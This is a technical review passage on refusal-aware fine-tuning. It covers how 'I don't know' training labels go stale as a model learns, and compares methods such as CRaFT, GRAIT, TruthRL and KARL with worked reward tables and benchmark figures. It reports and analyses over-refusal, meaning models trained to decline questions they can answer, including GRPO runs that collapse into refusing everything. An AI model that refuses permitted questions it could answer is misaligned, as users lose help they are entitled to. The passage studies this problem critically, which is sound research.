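The most direct way to find stale labels is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the real run and test each one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this after each of 20 epochs. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes that the Gene Ontology, a biological reference database, assigns to its terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on those and 400 others.

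Of the 379 untrained terms that the initial model got wrong, 22 (5.8%) became correct at some point. A seven-digit code is hard to guess, so the model probably already had some information about most of these 22. Half of the gains came within the first three epochs. Across both groups, 24 of the 43 codes that the initial model got right turned wrong at least once. Codes for terms in the training data were much less likely to turn wrong.

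These counts record only the first change. A code that was wrong after epoch 4 and right from epoch 5 onwards counts as lost, and one that was right only once counts as gained. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but a tiny change in the parameters can still switch the answer when two codes are almost equally probable. The number of codes wrong at the end of the run would be more useful for judging labels.

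The study also suggests a much simpler forecast than a rehearsal. Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers per term at temperature 1 and noted whether any was right. At any given point in training, an untrained term with at least one right answer was about 14 times as likely to become correct as one with none, after adjusting for how common the term and its code were. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 22 gains (95% confidence interval 4 to 43), but it agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning rarely helps with questions the initial model never got right. Because the initial test already provides this information, researchers should have to show that a rehearsal forecasts better.

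Researchers can also retest a model at more points in its history if they test fewer facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked 235 facts through 102 checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. Almost all of these checkpoints come from pre-training, with only one from each of three later stages. One checkpoint per stage is enough to compare the stages, but not to show when a label went out of date during a fine-tuning run.

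### Following the training loss

Training already calculates a loss for every example, so a developer could track it without extra computation. If a question's target is an answer, a falling loss means the model is becoming more likely to give that answer, but if the target is "I don't know", it means only that the model is becoming more likely to refuse. CRaFT calculates the loss only on the assigned target, so for the "I don't know" questions, whose labels might be stale, the recorded losses don't measure how likely the model is to give the correct answer.

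A developer could add that information by calculating the probability of the reference answer from time to time, without training on it. This takes one forward pass per question, in which the model processes the text once and generates nothing. The score has no sampling error, but it covers only one wording of the answer. It can also fall just because the model has learned to refuse, so the developer would need to compare it with the probabilities of some wrong answers.

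### Asking the model or reading its internal states

Another way to avoid generating answers is to ask the model whether it could answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the probability of "yes" as a score and tested how well it predicted whether the model's greedy answer was right. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

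After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 TriviaQA questions with correct answers, the AUROC of these judgements fell from 0.688 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on test questions outside the training data, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. In a separate comparison of seven models, AUROC fell for six, even though all seven gave more correct answers.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model to judge better which questions it can answer. They saved checkpoints while it was learning new answers, recorded which questions each checkpoint got right, and used these changing labels to train a separate set of LoRA parameters that acts as a judge. In a test with three successive updates, they kept one judge fixed after the first update and retrained another after each update. A false "yes" is when the judge predicts that the model can answer a question that it gets wrong.

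| Update | AUROC, fixed judge | AUROC, retrained judge | False "yes" rate, fixed judge | False "yes" rate, retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

The model's accuracy on the same test questions hardly changed, going from 65.9% to 64.4% and then 66.1%. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to replace the judge. It is unclear from these results whether the model gained some answers and lost about as many others, or whether the updates changed its internal states so that the old judge no longer worked properly.

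In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe that reads a model's internal states. Given only a name, the probe estimates how many questions about that person or thing the model would answer correctly. For LLaMA2-7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with actual accuracy.

They then fine-tuned the model separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects and used the original probe to estimate each fine-tuned model's accuracy. Average accuracy on the trained subjects rose by 0.16, and the probe's estimate rose by 0.18. For other subjects, accuracy fell but the estimates hardly changed. In 85 cases chosen because they showed this mismatch, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49.

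The information seems to have still been in the model, as the probe indicated. When Gottesman and Geva copied a subject's internal state from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model to its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later processing, average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. *MoRFI* (2026) reports similar evidence. It tracks internal features that change steadily as models train on more unknown facts or for more epochs, and adjusting such features restored some lost answers. Between 72% and 87% of the restored facts were ones that a model fine-tuned only on known facts could also produce.

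Gains in knowledge make "I don't know" labels wrong, so for refusal-aware tuning, missing these losses may matter less than missing gains. The probe did detect gains, but only after the model had trained on text about the subject, which isn't how questions labeled "I don't know" become answerable. It also gives one score per subject, so it can't show which of several questions about the same person the model can now answer. An and colleagues probe individual responses, but they do so to select training data before fine-tuning starts.

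### What each method costs

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each of 10,000 open questions. This initial test requires generating 100,000 answers, whichever method follows. The table shows the extra work for a real run of three epochs with a checkpoint after each one, except where it states another number.

| Method | Extra answers generated | Other extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal run | 100,000 | 3,000 training examples, counting repeats |
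| Rehearsal run plus a second test of the initial model | 200,000 | 3,000 training examples, counting repeats |
| Retesting 3 checkpoints | 300,000 | none |
| Retesting 20 checkpoints | 2,000,000 | none |
| Following the training loss | 0 | none |
| Scoring the reference answers | 0 | 30,000 forward passes |
| Fixed probe or judge | 0 | 30,000 forward passes, and training the probe once |
| Probe or judge retrained each time on 1,000 retested questions | 30,000 | 30,000 forward passes, and training the probe three times |

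Generating one greedy answer per question would cut the compute for retesting to a tenth but give much coarser scores. With multiple-choice questions, a single forward pass gives the probabilities of all the options. Retesting three checkpoints then takes 30,000 passes, about the same as using a probe, so there is little reason to accept the probe's errors.

Developers who only want to know how many labels have gone out of date can retest a random sample. Collecting ten answers to each of 1,000 questions at three checkpoints takes 30,000 answers. This estimates the overall share of stale labels to within about three percentage points, not counting errors in the individual scores, but it doesn't identify which of the other 9,000 questions have stale labels.

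A rehearsal also gives its forecast before the real run, when the developer can still choose the data. Checkpoints show what has happened, but by then the model has trained on some of the stale labels. The developer has to correct the labels partway through or restart from the initial model.

Starting again may waste little computation, because most of a rehearsal's computation goes into testing. As a rule of thumb, training on one example takes as much computation as three forward passes. Training on the rehearsal's 3,000 examples is then equivalent to about 9,000 passes, while the retest generates 100,000 answers, each of which takes at least one pass. A full trial of the real run, with all 10,000 examples for three epochs, would be equivalent to about 90,000 passes. Counting one retest for each, the full trial would take less than twice as much computation as the short rehearsal, and it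 would use the same refusals, prompts and learning rate as the real run.

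## How outdated "I don't know" labels affect the trained model

Finding stale labels is only worth the computation if they harm the trained model. They could plausibly cause over-refusal, but it is hard to tell how much they cause in practice, because several other features of refusal-aware tuning also make models decline questions they could answer.

### One training step on a stale label

Suppose that, midway through training, the model answers the Aldburn library question with "Ines Calloway" half the time, but the label is still "I don't know". A training step raises the target's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other response's score in proportion to that response's probability. The table treats each response as a single token and exaggerates the size of the step:

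| Response | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ines Calloway" | 50% | −0.5 | 31% |
| "Tomas Reed" | 30% | −0.3 | 23% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | +0.8 | 46% |

An outdated "I don't know" label lowers the correct answer's score the most because that answer was the most probable. The better the model has learned the name, the larger the drop. Calloway's lead over Reed also shrinks, so the model may get worse at answering the question even if a later prompt stops it from refusing.

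Training on an "I don't know" example also affects how the model responds to similar questions. In *GRAIT*, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each such example affected refusals of unknown questions and of known ones. On MMLU, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.886 in tests on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. So the examples that best teach a model to refuse questions it can't answer also tend to make it refuse ones it can. This happens even when every label is up to date. An outdated label may make this worse, because the model now processes the labeled question much like others it can answer, but this is a conjecture.

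Training on correct answers may do little to counteract this at first. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the average gradient for answers was almost at right angles to the average gradient for refusals (an inner product of 0.008, compared with 0.103 for answers with answers). To a first approximation, a training step on an answer therefore doesn't change how likely the model is to refuse. That should change once the model often refuses questions it can answer, because each answer example then makes a likely refusal less likely.

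### A worked example of label errors

Suppose the initial model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions in a dataset. Partway through training, it can also answer 10 of the other 40, but it can no longer answer 4 of the original 60.

| Label | Questions | Still matches the model | Stale | Share stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 60 | 56 | 4 | 7% |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
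| All | 100 | 86 | 14 | 14% |

The model now knows the answers to 66 questions, only six more than before, but 14 labels are wrong. Further training on the four answers it lost would probably restore them, so the lasting harm is likely to come from the ten outdated "I don't know" labels.

The share of stale labels also depends on how many refusals the developer includes. If the developer used CRaFT's mix of four refusals for every answer, and the error rate for each kind of label stayed the same, 21% of all labels would be stale instead of 14%.

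### Static conflict

Static conflict exists before training starts, even when every label is up to date. Suppose the model knows who designed the library in Aldburn but not who designed the one in a neighbouring town. The two questions are worded almost identically and produce similar internal states, but the target answer is a name for the first and "I don't know" for the second. Each training step on one question then makes the model less likely to give the target answer to the other.

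To measure this, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal state for each question labelled "I don't know" with its internal states for all the questions labelled with an answer. They counted a conflict if the closest match had a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.97. Sorting questions by correctness alone produced many conflicts, and sorting them by both correctness and certainty produced fewer.

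They argue that correctness can jump between two similar questions while certainty changes smoothly. This argument isn't convincing for multiple-choice questions, because the probability of the right option is just as smooth a function of the internal state as the entropy. A better explanation may be that correctness depends on the reference answer, which isn't part of the model's input. A model can give option A the same probability on two similar questions and be right on only one. Certainty depends only on the model's own output, so similar internal states should give similar values.

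### How CRaFT chooses its training data

CRaFT uses certainty to reduce static conflict and the rehearsal run to reduce dynamic conflict. Zhu and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in April 2025. The selection works as follows:

1. Questions with correctness at or above a threshold become candidates for answer labels.
2. Questions below the threshold become candidates for "I don't know" labels only if their correctness fell during the rehearsal. Questions with low but rising correctness are dropped.
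3. The final answer examples are the candidates with the highest certainty, and the final refusal examples are those with the lowest.

If the model answers a question with "Tomas Reed" ten times out of ten, that question is unlikely to be labeled "I don't know", because the model's certainty is high. The model is therefore rarely trained to decline questions that it answers confidently but wrongly.

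The published description leaves some doubt about what the researchers ran. The algorithm also drops questions whose correctness stayed the same, while a figure caption mentions only those whose correctness rose. This makes a big difference on TriviaQA, because a question with no right answers in ten can't score any lower, so the algorithm as printed would drop every question the model never got right.

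The MMLU numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.5 and the standard rehearsal, only 1,604 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's 5,175 low-scoring questions would remain as candidates for refusal, but the stated mix includes 4,000 refusals. The researchers must have used a higher threshold, fewer refusals or repeated examples, and any of these could affect how often the model refuses.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

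Zhu and colleagues compare models with a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). They plot each model as a point, with its share of correct answers on the horizontal axis and its share of wrong answers on the vertical axis. The initial model is at (c₀, w₀), the tuned model at (c, w), and a perfect model at (1, 0). The cross product of two vectors (a, b) and (d, e) is ae − bd, which is twice the area of the triangle they form with the origin, with a sign that shows which vector lies below the other. THS divides the tuned model's cross product with the initial model by the perfect model's:

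THS = (c · w₀ − w · c₀) / (1 · w₀ − 0 · c₀) = c − w · (c₀ / w₀)

On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct initially got 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong. After CRaFT it got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong, so its score is 53.3 − 9.6 × (66.8 / 33.1), or about 34.

A model that declines questions at random loses the same share of its right and wrong answers, so it scores zero, as does a model that declines every question. A positive score therefore means that the model declines questions it would have gotten wrong more often than ones it would have gotten right, or that it has learned something.

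One wrong answer cancels out c₀/w₀ correct answers. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, this ratio is 2.0 on MMLU, 4.1 on ARC-Challenge and 0.7 on Natural Questions. A wrong answer therefore counts about six times as much on ARC-Challenge as on Natural Questions, though it may do a user no more harm.

### Results with and without the rehearsal filter

To isolate the effect of the rehearsal, Zhu and colleagues also trained models on data chosen by correctness and certainty only. In this table, the share of declined questions is whatever remains after right and wrong answers, and each pair of figures gives the result without the filter and then with it:

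| Model | Test | THS | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 13.0 → 12.5 | 39.7% → 43.9% | 29.3% → 19.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | ARC-Challenge | 13.5 → 12.6 | 51.4% → 54.7% | 16.3% → 9.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | TriviaQA | 21.1 → 23.3 | 45.2% → 38.5% | 34.3% → 48.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Natural Questions | 5.2 → 6.5 | 21.2% → 15.8% | 40.0% → 61.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 27.2 → 34.0 | 57.5% → 53.3% | 27.2% → 37.1% |
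| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 13.9 → 21.4 | 75.8% → 74.1% | 9.3% → 13.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 12.8 → 21.5 | 49.1% → 43.5% | 32.9% → 45.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Natural Questions | −5.8 → 0.4 | 22.3% → 19.0% | 36.1% → 53.5% |

The filter raised THS in six of the eight cases, but in all six the model declined more questions and gave fewer correct answers. In the other two, THS fell slightly, and the model declined fewer questions and gave more correct answers. If the filter worked mainly by removing outdated refusals, we would expect the opposite.

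Part of the filter's gain on open questions makes up for a loss caused by the certainty rule. On TriviaQA, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had a THS of 18.8 with labels based on correctness alone. Using certainty as well lowered it to 12.8, and adding the filter then raised it to 21.5. When Zhu and colleagues added the filter to labels based on correctness alone, the results for this model were mixed. THS rose from 20.4 to 25.0 on MMLU and from 18.8 to 20.5 on TriviaQA, but fell from 12.2 to 6.5 on ARC-Challenge.

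The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct also depend on the size of the rehearsal:

| Rehearsal examples | THS on MMLU | THS on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 13.9 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 28.4 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (standard) | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| 1,629 | 31.2 | 13.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to rehearsal size, because CRaFT beat the other methods at every size. But compared with their own version without the filter, CRaFT showed almost no gain on MMLU with 200 rehearsal examples, and no gain on ARC-Challenge with 500 or 1,629. The standard size gave the best score on both tests. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, the results were much steadier, between 23.2 and 23.9 for all four sizes, compared with 21.1 without the filter.

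Some of this variation could be noise. With 1,540 test questions, a single THS on MMLU has a standard error of about 2.3 points. On ARC-Challenge it is about 5 points, because there are fewer questions and each wrong answer counts for more. Testing two models on the same questions cancels some of this error, but differences between training runs add more.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't prove that stale labels were the problem, because dropping most of the low-scoring MMLU questions also changes the mix of topics and how certain the model was about the questions that remain. A useful control would drop the same number of questions at random, matched for correctness and certainty. If the rehearsal filter still did better, its forecasts would probably be the reason.

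### Fewer wrong answers, but more refusals

Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT alleviates over-refusal. The raw results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU don't support this:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Initial model, told to decline if it doesn't know | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 |
| Plain correctness labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
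| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |

Per hundred questions, the CRaFT model declined 22.6 more than the model trained on plain correctness labels, and gave 12.0 fewer wrong answers and 10.6 fewer right ones. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have removed about 17 right answers. The extra refusals were therefore more selective than chance, but nearly half of them still replaced a correct answer.

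On this test, CRaFT is better than plain correctness labels if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than about 0.9 right ones, which seems reasonable for medical or legal questions. But the benefit is fewer wrong answers, and THS can't show whether over-refusal fell, because it doesn't separate refusals the model should have made from those it shouldn't have. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than plain correctness labels in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, the exception being LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions.

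### Other causes of over-refusal

A model can decline too many questions without any refusal training. When Zhu and colleagues told LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it declined 33.0% of the MMLU questions and its accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Outdated labels could not have caused this, because they had not fine-tuned the model. Given the same instruction, the model trained on plain correctness labels declined less than half as often.

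Whether a trained model refuses at all can depend on whether the prompt includes a refusal instruction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with this instruction in half of its prompts. When the researchers left it out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Two experiments with different test prompts may therefore give very different refusal rates even if their labels are the same.

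The share of refusals in the training data also affects how often the trained model answers. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct initially had a correctness below 0.5 on about 37% of the MMLU questions and 48% of the TriviaQA questions, but refusals made up 80% of Zhu and colleagues' training examples. An and colleagues (April 2026) varied this share in a training set of 20,000 examples. Models trained with fewer refusals gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. The effect was large on TriviaQA and science exam questions, and smaller on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Since Zhu and colleagues used the same ratio for all their refusal-trained models, it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have raised refusals in all of them.

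It also makes a large difference which answers the developer includes. In *GRAIT*, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with three different choices of known examples and tested it on MMLU:

| Known examples in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

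The lowest-scoring known questions are the most similar to the unknown ones, so the last row should have the most static conflict, and it has the fewest refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels kept the model from learning to refuse effectively. Static conflict would then cause too few refusals here, although their CRaFT paper says it causes over-refusal. The same effect may also explain much of CRaFT's high refusal rate on MMLU, since CRaFT selects the known questions about which the model is most certain.

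*GRAIT* reran earlier methods on open questions with LoRA, whereas the CRaFT experiments had updated all of the model's parameters for such questions. With plain correctness labels, the share of TriviaQA questions that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct declined dropped from 41.4% to 15.1%. CRaFT's THS dropped from 21.5 to 2.0, a much larger change than any the rehearsal filter produced. The learning rate also differed, so LoRA may not fully explain these drops.

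Other refusal training can interact with these labels. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares models trained to decline both unsafe requests and questions they can't answer. Models given safety training before "I don't know" training lost substantial factual accuracy and general ability, while models trained in the opposite order kept both. Adding "I don't know" training to a model that already has safety training may therefore lead to over-refusal.

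Labels can also be wrong from the start. An and colleagues blame over-refusal partly on questions near the boundary between known and unknown, where a lucky guess or a badly formatted answer decides the label. They trained Qwen3-8B on the quarter of examples that a probe placed farthest from the boundary and, separately, on the nearest quarter. The model's combined score for answering and abstaining on TriviaQA was 77.6 with the farthest quarter and 73.2 with the nearest. But questions near the boundary are also the most likely to change status during training, so this experiment can't separate labels that were wrong at the start from labels that became outdated.

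A check in *GRAIT* suggests that borderline labels may not matter much. Lowering the correctness threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 removed "I don't know" labels from many questions that a little training could make answerable, but LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's THS on MMLU rose only from 36.3 to 37.4. But the method uses gradients to select a small subset of the refusals, so it may have left out many of the borderline questions even at 0.7.

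Gao and colleagues (April 2026) provide the clearest evidence that a model trained without fixed labels can still learn to refuse too much. They trained models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 53.6% of Natural Questions, up from 6.0%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 83.0% and answered 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0%.

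The cause seems to be how GRPO compares responses to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals get above-average rewards, so training makes them more likely. A model that rarely gets a question right therefore often learns to decline before it can learn the answer, even though every reward is based on its current responses.

Gao and colleagues also trained both models on fixed labels from Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then declined to answer 87.8% of ARC-Challenge questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. These multiple-choice questions look very different from the training data, so a model can learn a general habit of declining, even on questions unlike the mislabelled ones.

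### Relabelling questions that stay unknown

A short experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) nearly eliminates stale labels as a cause. In the PaLM 2-S training set with equal numbers of Known and Unknown questions, they replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". Few of these labels should go out of date, because few Unknown questions become answerable without training on their answers.

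| Training targets for Unknown questions | Stopping point | Share of test questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Correct, of all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Best epoch | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Reference answers | Epoch 50 | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Best epoch | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| "I don't know" | Epoch 50 | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

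The last column follows from the two before it. Gekhman and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% with longer training, and conclude that the new labels seem to reduce overfitting. The total number of correct answers partly supports this conclusion, since it fell by 1.9 points with refusal labels, compared with 4.2 points with reference answers.

But the share of questions the model answered also fell by 3.1 points, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered didn't improve. So, on balance, it would have been no more likely to get the newly declined questions wrong than the ones it still answered.

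The model trained on refusals also over-refused at the best epoch. It answered 6.7 percentage points fewer of all test questions correctly than the model trained on reference answers. It declined 41.3% of the questions, so at least about one in six of its refusals were to questions the other model answered correctly. Stale labels and too many refusals in the training data are unlikely to explain this, since the Unknown labels were unusually reliable and the training mix was even. The model probably also learned to refuse questions that resembled the Unknown ones. The experiment covers only PaLM 2-S, and stale labels could add more to the effect under a less strict labelling rule.

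### Why test scores go out of date too

Many scores for refusal-aware tuning count a refusal as correct if the initial model got the question wrong. If the tuned model can now answer the question, it still gets credit for refusing, which is the behavior that outdated labels teach.

Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example are a test set. One model answers the 66 questions it can now answer correctly and declines the other 34. Another model follows the old labels exactly, so it declines the 40 questions labeled "I don't know" and answers the other 60, getting 4 of them wrong.

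| | Follows current knowledge | Follows old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 56 |
| Wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Declined | 34 | 40 |
| Correct answers plus "right" refusals | 96 | 96 |
| An and colleagues' combined score | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| THS | 66 | 50 |

The fourth row follows Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate. The two models tie because each of the ten newly correct answers adds a point but replaces a refusal that would also have earned one. The combined score from An and colleagues ranks the worse model higher. It averages how well a model answers the questions the initial model knew and how well it declines the others. Their scoring table has no entry for a question that changes from wrong to right, so the ten new answers add nothing to the score, while declining the four lost questions counts as a mistake.

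Zhu and colleagues raise this problem in their CRaFT paper with two hypothetical models that each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 20 wrong answers and the second gives 15. The honesty score that Yang and colleagues proposed is 0.800 for the first model and 0.794 for the second, even though the second makes fewer mistakes.

THS avoids this error because it uses only the totals of right and wrong answers. To measure over-refusal, researchers must find out what the tuned model could answer now. The option probabilities show this for multiple-choice questions, but with open questions a refusal hides the answer. One solution is to train a second model on the same known answers without refusals, and count how many of the questions the first model declined it gets right. That would only approximate what the first model knows, since training on refusals may have changed its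 knowledge as well as its willingness to answer.

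## Updating the labels while training goes on

One way to avoid outdated labels is to discard the questions whose labels are most likely to change. Another is to pause training from time to time, retest the model and update the labels. Reinforcement learning allows the most frequent updates, because the model answers each question just before training on it.

### Removing doubtful questions before training

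An and colleagues (April 2026) test the model once and then discard most of the training questions:

1. Put 10,000 TriviaQA questions to the initial model and mark its answers.
2. Train a probe to predict from the model's internal state x, at the last token of a question, whether its answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, between "known" and "unknown" states.
3. Apply the probe to the remaining TriviaQA questions and calculate how far each one is from the boundary: distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.
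4. Keep the 25% of questions that are farthest away. Those on the known side keep their reference answers, and the others get "I don't know".

A second version of the method reads the internal state after the model has written an answer. The table shows the combined score for answering and abstaining after training Qwen3-8B on different selections:

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
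|---|---|---|
| Random selection (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Farthest 25%, state before the answer | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Farthest 25%, state after the answer | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |

An and colleagues' conclusion that sampling ten answers works less well than their method holds only for the first version of the probe. Sampling did at least as well as the second version. Keeping too few questions also lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 on TriviaQA when only the farthest 6.25% were kept.

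Discarding the questions near the boundary should also leave fewer labels that go out of date, but these scores can't confirm it, because they still measure refusals against what the initial model knew. The remaining labels stay fixed for the whole run, as they do in CRaFT, where Zhu and colleagues apply the filter once, before the real training starts.

### Relabelling between rounds

Researchers have used repeated relabelling for other kinds of classifier. *SENT* (2021) did so for relation extraction, in which a program reads a sentence and decides how two things named in it are related, such as a person and a birthplace. Many of the original training labels are wrong, so in each round the method trains a classifier for several epochs, filters out examples that look mislabelled, gives some of them new labels, and starts training a new classifier on the improved data.

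Restarting from the initial model would cause trouble in refusal-aware tuning. In relation extraction, the right label for a sentence is the same for every classifier, but whether "I don't know" is the right label depends on what the model knows. Suppose a developer trains for one epoch, finds that the model can now name the architect of the Aldburn library, changes the label to "Ines Calloway" and restarts from the initial model. The new label fits the model after that epoch, but the restarted model can't yet name the architect.

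Continuing from the checkpoint avoids this mismatch but creates a different problem, because the checkpoint has already learned to refuse. If the retest counts refusals as failures, a question that the model has wrongly learned to decline gets the label "I don't know" again. To prevent this, the developer could ask the model for its best guess during the retest, or train a separate system to decide when the model should answer. Fu and colleagues used a separate judge, which they retrained after each update. It had its own parameters, so its training couldn't stop the model from answering.

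### A fixed reward for refusing

Developers can avoid using labels altogether by training with reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with the fixed reward that Gao and colleagues later tested: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

If the model is right with probability p when it attempts a question, the expected reward for an attempt is:

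p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected score for answering is higher than the 0 for refusing when p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is above 0.5. If p rises past 0.5 during training, answering becomes the better choice, and nobody has to revise a label.

Wei and colleagues report that this reward lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of wrong answers on Natural Questions from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its share of correct answers barely changed (43.9% before and 43.8% after). In the test by Gao and colleagues, the same model's share of correct answers fell by 3.8 points. Both groups found a drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4.2 points in Wei and colleagues' paper and 11.1 in Gao and colleagues'.

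The training data may explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use only 656 training questions from a different benchmark, CRAG, and attribute this set to the TruthRL paper. If the original TruthRL models were trained on that set, they had far fewer distinct questions from which to learn to refuse.

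### How KARL sets the reward

KARL (Gao and colleagues, April 2026) makes the reward for refusing depend on what the model can currently answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the method counts the question as known if at least one is correct and as unknown otherwise.

| | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARL, known question | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| KARL, unknown question | does not occur | +1 | −1 |
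| Fixed three-way reward, any question | +1 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. Suppose the model's eight responses to the Aldburn question are one "Ines Calloway", four wrong names and three refusals. KARL counts the question as known, so the correct answer gets a reward of +1 and the other seven responses get −1. The rewards have an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 + 0.75) / 0.66, or about +2.65, and every other response gets about −0.38.

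Now suppose the group has five wrong names, three refusals and no "Ines Calloway". The question counts as unknown, so each refusal gets a reward of +1 and each wrong name gets −1. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.29.

| Group of eight | Response | Advantage, KARL | Advantage, fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 refusals | Correct answer | +2.65 | +1.98 |
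| | Refusal | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| 0 correct, 5 wrong, 3 refusals | Refusal | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.77 | −0.77 |

For the group without a correct answer, the two methods give identical advantages. GRPO rescales the rewards, so when a group contains only two kinds of response, it matters which kind earns more but not how much more. KARL's reward and the fixed reward therefore differ only for groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals at the same time. In such groups KARL always makes refusing less likely, while the fixed reward makes it more likely if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. (Wei and colleagues describe their reward as penalising refusals whenever a group contains a correct answer, but the first group in the table is a counterexample.)

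### Constant refusal and the two stages

Training with the fixed reward can produce a model that refuses every question. Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the groups that could affect how often the model refuses contained only wrong answers and refusals, so they pushed the model towards refusing. Refusals also have much the same wording for every question, so a training step that makes refusing more likely on one question probably makes it more likely on others, while a step that makes a particular name more likely as an answer has no such general effect.

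Once the model refuses every question, all eight rewards in each group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards can't train the model to answer again. Llama reached this point quickly when Gao and colleagues used the fixed reward with 64 questions per training step. With 128 or 256 questions per step, it still lost accuracy early in training, but less severely.

KARL's reward can't prevent this outcome by itself, because it treats groups of wrong answers and refusals in the same way as the fixed reward does. The method therefore divides training into two stages, which by default are equally long:

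1. In the first stage, half of the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On these questions, a group without a correct answer has no effect on the model, so it can't teach the model to refuse. The other half use KARL's own reward, which keeps some refusals in the model's responses.
2. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The aim is to turn the wrong answers that remain into refusals.

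The model has to keep refusing some questions during the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used the simple reward for every question in that stage, the model stopped refusing and didn't start again in the second. It ended with 55.5% correct answers, 44.5% wrong ones and no refusals. KARL can only reward a refusal if the model produces one, so a model that never refuses can't learn to refuse from it either.

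### Results on Natural Questions

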